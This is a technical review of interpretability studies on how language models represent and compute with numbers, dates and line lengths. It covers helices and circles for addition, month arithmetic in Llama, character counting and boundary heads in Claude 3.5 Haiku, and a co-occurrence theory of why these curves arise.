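For addition, the helix comes closest to reproducing the effect of the whole activation, and most of its effect comes from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit numbers in any order. Removing the helix's dimensions impaired addition about as much as removing the entire activation.

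Plain PCA does better than the helix on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. On division, even the polynomial does as well as the helix. The equation is the most telling case because its answer is just *a*. The model seems to use information that the helix leaves out when it repeats a number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers, a and b, to the final token. At that token, feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-function helix for a + b restored the answer better than 27 principal components did.

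The helix also fitted the numbers being added in Pythia and Llama, but the helix for a + b had a weaker effect in Llama. The researchers suspected that Llama's feed-forward networks, which have a different design, also support other methods.

A linear probe would have given a misleading picture of how GPT-J adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to the model's number activations with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. An R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 over the range 0 to 99, which is enough to make most sums wrong.

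### Periodic patterns are easy to find

The causal tests matter because periodic patterns are very common. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how number vectors change from one number to the next and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system tested, including static word embeddings. Even a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks.

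They then trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text and fitted linear classifiers for a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer but did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10.

The two measurements can disagree because a peak at period 10 requires only that the ten groups of numbers sharing a last digit have different average vectors. If the vectors within each group scatter widely enough, the groups overlap and no linear classifier can separate them. Fu and colleagues proved that reading off the remainder requires some periodic signal, but that no amount of it is sufficient.

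In another experiment, they replaced each number in the training text with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often it occurs. The peaks remained, but the classifier's score fell to chance. We therefore can't infer much from a peak alone about what a model has learned about numbers, let alone whether it adds with them.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does not turn through the month circle, which would take it from August at 240 degrees to 420, the same as 60, the angle for February.

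They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and gave it plain sums for comparison. For offsets of up to 12 months, the model was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but only about two thirds of the time when it had to pass December. This was a first clue that the model doesn't add on a circle, where passing December is no harder than passing any other month. The clue is weak, though, because the closely related Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right when Engels and colleagues tested it with their own prompt and scored only the name of the month.

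Stronger evidence comes from swapping information between prompts. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a small set of directions until swapping the coordinates along them changes the answer in a specified way. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December.

Just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, swapping the starting month at the final token worked 93% of the time, and swapping the number of months worked 98% of the time. Immediately after that network, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work. The addition therefore happens largely in that network. The same change occurs there for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

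The researchers then moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February. Such transfers between tasks gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they worked about as well as asking the model directly.

In the other direction, Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model answered 14. Across the month questions, it gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and it never gave a month. The researchers suggest the extra hundred appears because the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit when it works with months.

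These transfers also separate 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. They would be the same point on a twelve-month circle, so layer 18 must contain more than a position on that circle. Even when the model got the month wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the transfer revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

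The results for weekdays are less consistent. Sums came out 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5, but a different experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues have no full explanation. The two numberings agree if Saturday counts as 10, because the circles involved in weekday questions have periods of 2, 5 and 10, and 0 and 10 fall at the same point on each of them.

Feucht and colleagues also used Engels and colleagues' probes to look for the weekday, month and hour circles. They found the circle for the starting day, month or hour at that word throughout the layers. At the final token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had done the addition.

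This absence alone is not conclusive. The probes search only the first five principal components, and in Mistral the answer's circle appeared only after Engels and colleagues subtracted the influence of the inputs. The transfers between tasks are better evidence, because they show that layer 18 contains the sum before the model reduces it to a month.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced most of layer 18's part in the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its feed-forward network. They chose the neurons whose output directions overlapped most with the subspace for the answers to plain sums. These 28 included nearly all the neurons that the same criterion picked out for weekdays, months and hours. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the researchers set either these neurons or all the others in that network to zero.

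| Task | Unchanged | The 28 set to zero | All others set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Months, up to 12 months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Hours, up to 24 hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Plain sums | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 that responds to seven hours after 06:00 also responds to seventeen hours after 16:00. Each group writes to the circle with its own period. The outputs in a group add up to an arrow that points to the right place on the circle, and no single neuron encodes the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 and period-10 arrows both point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5 or 10.

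Each neuron in Llama's feed-forward networks computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. The formula for adding angles needs products of this kind. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one factor mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the offset. In one period-5 neuron, the first factor responds to starting hours that are multiples of five and the second to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. However, the study doesn't establish that the neurons carry out the angle-addition formula.

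Two of the neurons track whether the answer is odd or even. When the researchers set only those two to zero, probability moved from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, which is expected if the small circles refine a rough estimate from the large ones. The set of 28 neurons is probably incomplete. When the researchers turned off every other neuron in the network, most of the new errors were in sums of two large numbers, which suggests that some neurons with long periods are missing from the set.

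### How strongly the circles control the answer

Feucht and colleagues also used steering to test the circles directly, which the neuron experiments don't do. They trained probes for the circles on plain sums, then used them to change the model's representation of the sum during questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", they would turn every circle from the angle for 7 to the angle for 6 and expect the model to answer June instead of July.

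Averaged over all prompts, the answers moved to the intended targets. Probes trained only on plain sums could change answers about months, which is good evidence that the tasks share these circles. However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, and Levy and Geva's digit edits also needed a large boost. Results also varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". For this reason, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, an interpretability company involved in the study, calls the researchers' account "compelling, but incomplete".

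One possible explanation is that the model also keeps the sum in directions outside the circles. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the answer the periodic directions carry. It used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controls the answer to a sum, then ordered the subspace's directions by how closely they matched the periodic ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 best-matched of the 16 directions recovered about 84% of the subspace's effect.

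In Google's Gemma 4 12B, the 11 best-matched directions out of 22 recovered only 23% of the effect. The other 11 recovered 7%, and the full effect appeared only with all 22 together. Gemma has a clear period-10 circle, on which answers line up by last digit from about layer 35, but Juan and colleagues call the periodic geometry "a signature, not a causal basis". When they steered along the periodic directions, the intended number became the top answer only about 5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 52% in Llama.

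Tokenization may explain part of the difference. Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, while Gemma outputs one digit at a time and must also represent the digits that come later. Juan and colleagues found 13 directions in Gemma's subspace that barely affect the digit it is currently outputting. When two answers shared a first digit, swapping their coordinates along those directions changed the digit after it to the expected one 78% of the time.

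### What remains of the 2024 claim

A circle in a model's activations is not evidence that the model calculates with it. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months but cannot do weekday or month addition. Llama-3.1-8B also has them, but it does its addition outside those circles.

Engels and colleagues' intervention results are still valid and are compatible with the later result. Llama has to convert the word "August" to the number 8, and may do this using the month circle at that word. Replacing August's point on the circle with another month's would then change the number that reaches layer 18, and therefore the answer. Their broader argument that some features need more than one dimension also still holds, because the circles with periods of 5 and 10 are such features.

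The claim that the weekday and month circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" for these questions is the part that fails, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral 7B may be different, since Engels and colleagues found their clearest circle for the answer there and Feucht and colleagues did not study it. Feucht and colleagues also did not test questions that count backwards, or work out how Llama turns 14 into February, the step where many of its errors arise.

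## Characters in a line: how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts

To predict text wrapped to a fixed width, a model has to work out how many characters fit on a line and how many the current line already has, whereas questions about months and sums include the numbers it needs. Source code, emails, scanned articles and court rulings are often wrapped this way, so a model trained on them has to learn where lines end. In October 2025 Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, from the lengths of single tokens to the decision to start a new line. They found that the model stores several of the quantities it needs along curves, and that some attention heads compare two quantities by rotating one curve onto another.

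### Does the next word fit?

In one prompt, no line is longer than 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and this word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a line break first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets both cases right.

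To do this, the model has to predict the next word, count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the predicted word. Its input contains none of these numbers, because the model receives each token as an index in a vocabulary, without its spelling. The maximum width is also uncertain, because an earlier line shows only that its own words fit and the next word did not.

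The researchers removed all line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, breaking only between words. At every width, Haiku predicts the breaks with high probability by the third line.

### Four descriptions of the count

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own. The linear probe for this count has an R² of 0.985 after layer 1 (the second layer, as numbering starts at 0). If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that score would mean a typical error of about 5 characters, enough to misjudge whether many words fit on the line.

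The counts lie along a curve rather than the probe's straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each of the 150 counts and applied PCA to the averages. Six components account for 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages trace a curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three they form a more complicated twist.

The researchers also found the count in a dictionary of 10 million latents, which they trained with a crosscoder, a method similar to a sparse autoencoder but covering several layers at once. Ten of these latents rise and fall smoothly with the count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two are active at most counts. The ranges get wider as the count grows, much as people distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. The researchers compare the latents to place cells, mammalian neurons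 that are each active when the animal is in a particular place.

The averages of activations rebuilt from these ten latents alone still followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. Ten directions are enough for 150 points because the relative strength of two neighbouring latents locates the points between them.

The fourth description is a set of 150 logistic probes, one for each count, which together give a probability for every possible value. Their typical error is again 5 characters, so the count is still approximate at this depth. Each probe responds most strongly near its own count, and its response drops and then rises faintly again at counts further away.

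### Ringing

Vectors for nearby character counts have a high cosine similarity. As the counts move apart, the similarity falls, turns negative, and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing", after the ripples that appear beside a sharp peak in signal processing. The average activations, the probe vectors and the latents' directions all show it.

A toy model shows how a shortage of dimensions can produce ringing. The model has 150 points around a circle, each with a vector of length 1 that is similar to those of its closest neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy with 150 dimensions. The model then keeps only the five dimensions that best preserve the similarities. If each vector was similar to only a few neighbours at the start, the results are roughly as follows.

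| Steps apart on the circle | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in 150 dimensions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity in 5 dimensions | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The five dimensions hold a constant and the sines and cosines of one and two turns around the circle, so the similarity at each distance is a constant plus two waves. The two waves add up to a peak at distance zero but can't cancel at every other distance, which leaves a dip at 45 steps and a smaller rise at 75.

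Ringing makes some distant counts look slightly alike, but the extra dimensions help separate nearby ones. On a plain two-dimensional circle, points 15 steps apart would have a similarity of 0.81 instead of 0.65.

A simulation of moving particles produced the same pattern. It placed 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippling curve with ringing. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball, a shape others had found for colours, dates and years.

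Two measurements of Haiku fit the toy model. Sines and cosines capture at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible. From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarity peaks also get sharper while the ringing gets stronger, as the toy model predicts. But the toy model treats all counts alike, so it doesn't explain why the ranges widen. It also takes the number of dimensions as given, so it can't explain why Haiku uses about six.

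### Adding up token lengths

The calculation starts with the model's token embeddings, which already encode each token's length. The probe vectors for lengths of 1 to 14 characters form a circle in their first two principal components and oscillate in the third.

The outputs of attention heads affect the count four times as much as those of the feed-forward networks. The main heads in layer 0 use the last line break as a reference point. For the first s tokens of a line, each of these heads attends only to the line break. It then spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens.

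A token has about 4 characters on average, so this attention pattern gives a rough count. While the head attends only to the line break, it writes a count of about 4 × s characters. Once it no longer attends to the line break, it writes about 4 × (s + r). If s is 4 and r is 8, the estimate rises from 16 characters near the start of the line to 48 further along. The head also adjusts its estimate when the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

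A single head of this kind can't distinguish the 15th token of a line from the 30th, because it has stopped attending to the line break in both cases. But the heads have different values of s and r, so each head's output changes over a different part of the line. In layer 0, each head's output moves along an almost straight path. These paths point in different directions, and the sum of the outputs traces a curve.

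Counts read from the five main heads in layer 0 have an R² of 0.93. With 11 heads from the first two layers, this rises to 0.97. The heads in layer 1 refine the count using both the rough count from layer 0 and the token lengths.

A similar process, using a partly different set of heads, measures the full width of each line and stores it at the line break. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one. The model might use the longest line, or give more weight to recent ones.

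### Boundary heads

The model now has the character count at the current token and the line width at the previous line break. Attention heads, called boundary heads in the study, compare the two through the dot product of query and key.

Gurnee and colleagues trained another 150 probes for the line width and compared them with the probes for the character count. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity is still only about 0.25. They then multiplied the count vectors by a boundary head's query matrix and the width vectors by its key matrix. This raised the highest similarity to almost 1 and moved it to where the count was slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

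The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. This works because a rotation can shift every point along the curve by the same amount, the same property that would let a head in GPT-2 find the token three places back. Haiku's curve has this property, as does any curve made of sines and cosines, but the curves from the particle simulation generally don't. Ringing also produces weak matches at the wrong counts, but the softmax, which turns scores into shares of attention, suppresses them.

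One boundary head would not be precise enough. The first of the three heads that the researchers examined in one layer produces similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. The table shows where each head's output changes most, and so where it best separates neighbouring values.

| Boundary head | Characters left where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

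Each head's output lies almost along a line, but the sum of the three outputs is a curve that spaces the values evenly. Two components explain 92% of the variance in the representation of characters left. This representation can be simpler than that of the full count because it covers a smaller range.

### A straight boundary for the decision

About 90% of the way through the model, activations represent both the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word. Each is represented along its own gentle curve, and the two curves lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

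Perpendicular directions keep the two numbers separate. If the model wrote both along the same direction, only their sum would remain, and 8 characters left with a 4-character word would look the same as 4 characters left with an 8-character word. When the numbers are separate, a weighted sum of the entries can subtract the word's length from the space left, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. For "aluminum", the result is 8 − 9 = −1, so the line should break. For "tin", it is 8 − 4 = 4, so the word fits.

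On real text, a classifier with a flat boundary in three dimensions separated places where the line should break from places where it shouldn't with an AUC of 0.91, which means that it ranks a random pair, one of each kind, correctly 91% of the time. Some of its errors arise because Haiku predicts the wrong next word.

The researchers also considered a more general mechanism, in which the model would take the probability of every word too long to fit and add it to the line break's. The words that fit would then keep the probabilities they have in the same text without line breaks. The two sets of predictions were quite different, so Haiku does not seem to work this way. The study leaves open how the model handles words made of several tokens.

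### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the character count by setting the count's leading principal components to zero in one early layer. This made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break but had little effect on predictions of other tokens.

They then changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt by substituting the average activation for a different count at the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers. Replacing only the part of the activation inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Substituting a different number of characters left, in its two-dimensional subspace, also changed the prediction.

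These results show that the model uses the subspaces, but they are weaker evidence that it needs the curve, because the study did not compare them with the effect of shifting activations along the probe's straight direction. The best evidence for the curve comes from the boundary heads' weights, which align the two sets of points at a nearly constant offset over a wide range of line widths.

The researchers also used their account to predict what would cause the model to make mistakes. In git diffs, which record changes to code, the string "@@" can mark where a new count should begin, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, these heads divided their attention between the string and the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line.

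They tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from its initial 0.79, but a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few strings, mostly related to code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", lowered the probability much more. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads generally disrupted the prediction more.

The effect also appeared when the model was asked directly which of two texts was shorter. Inserting "@@" into the longer text could make the model choose it as the shorter one. But if the part after "@@" was still longer than the other text, the model chose the other text. This is what we would expect if the heads start counting at "@@".

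### Latents, curves and the "complexity tax"

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of one object. A count of 50 can be described as a pair of latents active at certain strengths, or as a point on the curve between their directions. Both descriptions contain the same information, apart from the error in reconstructing activations from latents.

The two descriptions differ in how much they leave to explain. Described in latents, a boundary head is a table of interactions between every count latent and every width latent. If there were ten of each, the table would have a hundred entries. The same head performs a single rotation when described in curves. The researchers call the extra pieces a "complexity tax" because the description in latents may be correct but is more complicated than it needs to be.

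The latents were still essential to the discovery. The team began with probes and interventions but made little progress, because they trained probes for the wrong quantities and did not expect the model to store the line width only at line breaks. They learned which quantities to look for from a map of how latents influence one another. The geometric description came later, and it was possible because researchers know how to label a token with its character count, but many quantities in a language model have no such label.

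Latents divide the curve into similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, so the researchers call this division "canonical". If larger dictionaries had cut the curve into ever smaller ranges, the division might have been arbitrary. The researchers did see some splitting, with three latents all covering roughly 20 to 45 characters. One was active at every line width, another mainly in wide text, and the third mainly near the end of the line.

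### The counting curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so replications must use other models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families of open models. The table shows how often the models predicted a line break in the right place, how well a linear probe recovered the character count at the best layer, and how much of the variance in the average activations three principal components explained at that layer.

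| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | R² of probe | Variance in 3 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (whole family) | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (whole family) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

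Model size does not explain the differences in line-break prediction. GPT-2 XL predicts only 20% of line breaks, compared with 64% for the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that GPT-2's training data contained too little wrapped text. Probe scores are also a poor guide to performance, since the smaller Pythia model has a slightly better probe score than the larger one but predicts far fewer line breaks.

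In the stronger models, the average activations form a smooth helix-like curve that takes up fewer dimensions than Haiku's. Sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B contain latents that are each active over one range of counts, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62 characters. The directions of the selected latents reproduce the curve almost completely in both models, but less well in GPT-2. Automatically written descriptions of these latents often failed to mention that they track position in a line.

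The curves in Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2-9B make one turn in about 155 characters, close to the width of the wrapped text. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) reports the same period in Llama-3.1-8B for text wrapped at the same width. For counts from 20 to 150, a helix with this period explained 69% of the variance in the three dimensions measured. Over a range extended to 300, it explained only 18%, because the activations did not make a second turn. The period therefore seems to depend on the range of counts, unlike the fixed periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the circles for addition.

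Todd and colleagues also tested whether Llama uses the count. At a width of 150, its predicted line breaks were off by 7.6 characters on average. Removing the count's three leading principal components at layer 5 raised this error to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions made no difference. However, removing the three directions of their probes (for the cosine, the sine and the count itself) had little effect at widths up to 150. So the directions used to read the count with a probe are not the ones the model depends on most.

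They then trained a small set of extra weights in the first six layers to make the model's count more like a perfect helix, without training it on line breaks. The average error for widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on wrapped text.

Two controls weaken this evidence for the helix. Training the model to arrange the count along a straight line reduced the error almost as much, to 8.4. When the researchers copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from changes elsewhere in the activations, and the shape itself contributed little.

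### Countdown heads in a larger model

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has heads like Haiku's boundary heads. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked this model to write sentences with a given number of words, ending in a given word. Three heads in layer 18 read the requested length from the prompt. One is most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end, so their total output grows as the end approaches.

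The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third string will end at the same length. It stores this length at the character that closes each earlier string. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at these characters with ones from prompts with shorter strings, the model usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

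As in Haiku, the keys for target lengths and the queries for current positions lie on two similar curves, with ringing. In two of the three heads, the query for a position best matches the key for the target length just reached. The third head matches earlier positions with longer targets, which fits its activity early in the sentence. The study extends the finding to another model, but it is not a fully independent check because two of its three authors also worked on the Haiku study.

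The researchers looked for other uses by searching ordinary text for places where the outputs of layer 18 resembled those near the end of a planned sentence. They found DNA sequences, tweets quoted in news articles, cryptographic hashes and the cells of text tables. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers did not test them with interventions.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* gives some evidence of how such curves develop. Chaudhari trained a much smaller transformer to break lines at one fixed width. The counting curve appeared fairly abruptly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the subspace that holds the count had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

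### Brackets, indentation and tables

Language models have to keep track of many other ordered quantities in text. Bassi and Tomar tested whether Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B also represent these as curves. They studied the order of magnitude of numbers (described earlier), how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, and the row and column of a table cell.

| Quantity | Components for 90% of the variance | Best probe score on held-out text |
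|---|---|---|
| Table column | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Indentation | 2–3 (1 in Qwen3-4B's middle layers) | 94–95% correct |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | R² 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar interpret the results for brackets and table columns as replicating the curve in Haiku. However, if one component holds more than 90% of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, whereas Haiku's character counts take six components to reach 95%. Gurnee and colleagues did find ringing and the baseball-seam shape for table rows and columns in Haiku itself.

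The bracket result is weaker still. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and only depth 0 is clearly separate. One outlier is enough to make a single component dominate, so the result doesn't establish an ordered scale. The probe was at least 99% accurate on its training data but only slightly more than 50% accurate on new text, which suggests that it learned which brackets tended to occur at which depth.

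Order of magnitude remains the clearest case of a quantity represented without a curve. Bassi and Tomar suggest that simple shapes appear when a token's identity is enough to determine the quantity, and that more complicated or disordered shapes appear when the model must combine information from several places. Haiku's character count doesn't fit this rule, because it depends on every token since the last line break and still forms an orderly curve. Bracket depth is also a poor example of the rule, because a closing bracket can occur at any depth, so its identity doesn't determine the depth.

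They also looked for heads that "twist" the representations, as Haiku's boundary heads do, by scoring how much each head's query matrix changes the distances between the averages. The highest score for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's highest-scoring heads for indentation kept the levels in order, but its highest-scoring heads for order of magnitude did not do the same for the numbers.

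But a pure rotation changes no distances, so a head that only rotated a curve would score zero. The measure therefore detects distortion but can miss the rotation that boundary heads perform. To find it, researchers would have to compare two quantities, such as the current column and the total number of columns, as the Haiku study did with character count and line width.

In a final test, Bassi and Tomar replaced the three leading components of each quantity with those from a token with a different value. Probe accuracy for indentation fell by 49 to 67 percentage points, while replacing random directions had almost no effect. The test measured only what a probe could read, so it did not establish whether the models use these components to predict the next token.

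## Months, years and cities in word statistics: why the curves appear

Circles for months and arcs for years appear in models with different designs and training data. Static word embeddings, which do no calculation, also hold enough information for a probe to place many cities and dates. Karkada and colleagues trace these patterns to the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and Karkada and colleagues prove that this regularity is enough to produce a circle.

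### From word counts to vectors

The theory starts from a table of word pairs. For words i and j, let P(i, j) be the probability of finding them close together in text, and let P(i)P(j) be what that probability would be if words fell at random. The table contains

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

This measure is 0 for two words that appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 for words that do so three times as often as expected, and −2 for words that never appear together.

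Karkada and others showed earlier that Word2Vec approximately learns vectors whose dot products reproduce this table. If the vectors have too few dimensions for the whole table, they capture only its strongest patterns. The table therefore largely determines the shape that any group of words makes.

### Twelve months on a circle

If January and February co-occur about as often as June and July, and the same holds for every other interval, then the dot product of two months' vectors is some function C(s) of the number of months s between them. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount doesn't change how often they co-occur. Real text comes close to this symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) found that separation alone explained 87% of the variance in co-occurrence between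 months in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia.

PCA on the months looks for patterns of twelve numbers, one per month, that the table of dot products returns unchanged except for a factor λ. The larger λ is, the more variance the pattern holds. A wave that completes k cycles in a year is such a pattern:

Σ C(s) cos(2πk(m + s)/12) = λ cos(2πkm/12), where λ = Σ C(s) cos(2πks/12)

Here m is the month, and both sums run over the twelve steps s around the year. Expanding the left side also gives sine terms, but these cancel because month m is equally similar to the months s steps ahead and s steps behind. The same calculation for the sine wave gives the same λ. Each k from 1 to 5 therefore gives two components with equal variance, a cosine and a sine, and plotting one against the other places the months on a circle.

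The size of each circle depends on C. The table shows the result if similarity halves with every month of separation.

| Cycles per year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 44% | 22% | 13% | 9% | 8% | 4% |

The slowest pair is the largest, so a plot of the first two components shows the months in calendar order around a circle. The next component completes two cycles per year and bends the circle into a saddle. Modell and colleagues found this kind of bending in the month and weekday circles from Mistral 7B. Those circles had looked flat because earlier plots showed only two dimensions.

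### Years, and why linear probes still work

Years do not form a loop as months do, since 1700 and 2020 are not neighbours. Karkada and colleagues solve the case in which the similarity between two years fades as exp(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the gap between them and a larger σ means slower fading. The components are still waves, but no two have the same frequency, so they no longer pair up into circles. The first is close to half a wave and mostly rises from the earliest year to the latest. The second separates the middle of the period from both ends. Together, these two trace an open arch, and later components add ripples to it.

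Linear probes do so well on curved representations because a weighted sum of enough of these waves approximates a straight line. For values spread evenly around a loop, the slowest pair of waves alone gives an R² of 0.61, the same as the one-turn circle in the first section. Adding the next pair raises R² to 0.76, and ten pairs reach 0.94. On an open interval, the first component alone predicts the value with an R² of 0.99 if it is exactly half a wave, from trough to peak.

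Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result for repeating quantities, provided that slower waves hold more variance. With r components, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for quantities such as dates, where one number locates each word, and at least as fast as 1/√r for places on a map, which need two. Halving this bound on the error takes twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

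They tested this on word embeddings for the 120 years from 1900, fitting the probe on half of them. The error on those 60 years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other 60 rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, because the probe could then fit its training years exactly, including their noise. A penalty on large weights removed this peak.

### How well real embeddings match

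The main tests used vectors built from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed a rippled arc, both close to the predicted curves. When Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, all 365 dates followed the predicted waves too.

The arc for years departs from the predictions at the two world wars, where it has kinks because Wikipedia covers those years far more heavily than others. May sits out of place among the months because "may" is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the components. The theory predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes well but usually gets the overall size of the curves wrong. Karkada and colleagues attribute this error to a simplifying assumption about the table that real text violates.

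Gemma 2 2B has similar curves in its activations. It splits years into digits, so it also represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 as unusually alike, which the theory does not predict. When the model is given only month names, May is out of place in every layer. When the month name follows the words "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer. Word counts can't explain this change because they give "may" the same associations in every sentence.

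For geography, Karkada and colleagues calculated the wave patterns that would appear if the co-occurrence of two US states depended only on distance. The leading patterns vary slowly across the map, such as from one side of the country to the other. Similar patterns appear in Wikipedia embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. This comparison is looser than the one for months because they chose the two constants in their co-occurrence model and judged the match by eye. They also omitted Gemma's largest component, which separated states with two-token names from the rest.

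### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

The circle does not come only from how months occur with each other. Karkada and colleagues set the table's entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and then built 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the entries' original values.

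The information survives in other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. To model this, Karkada and colleagues give each seasonal word i a favourite time of year tᵢ and let its probability at time t be

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g peaks at zero and falls off on either side. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words then depends only on the gap between their favourite times, so the symmetry follows without a separate assumption. The strength of the seasonal waves also grows with the number of seasonal words. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects a pattern that thousands of other entries support.

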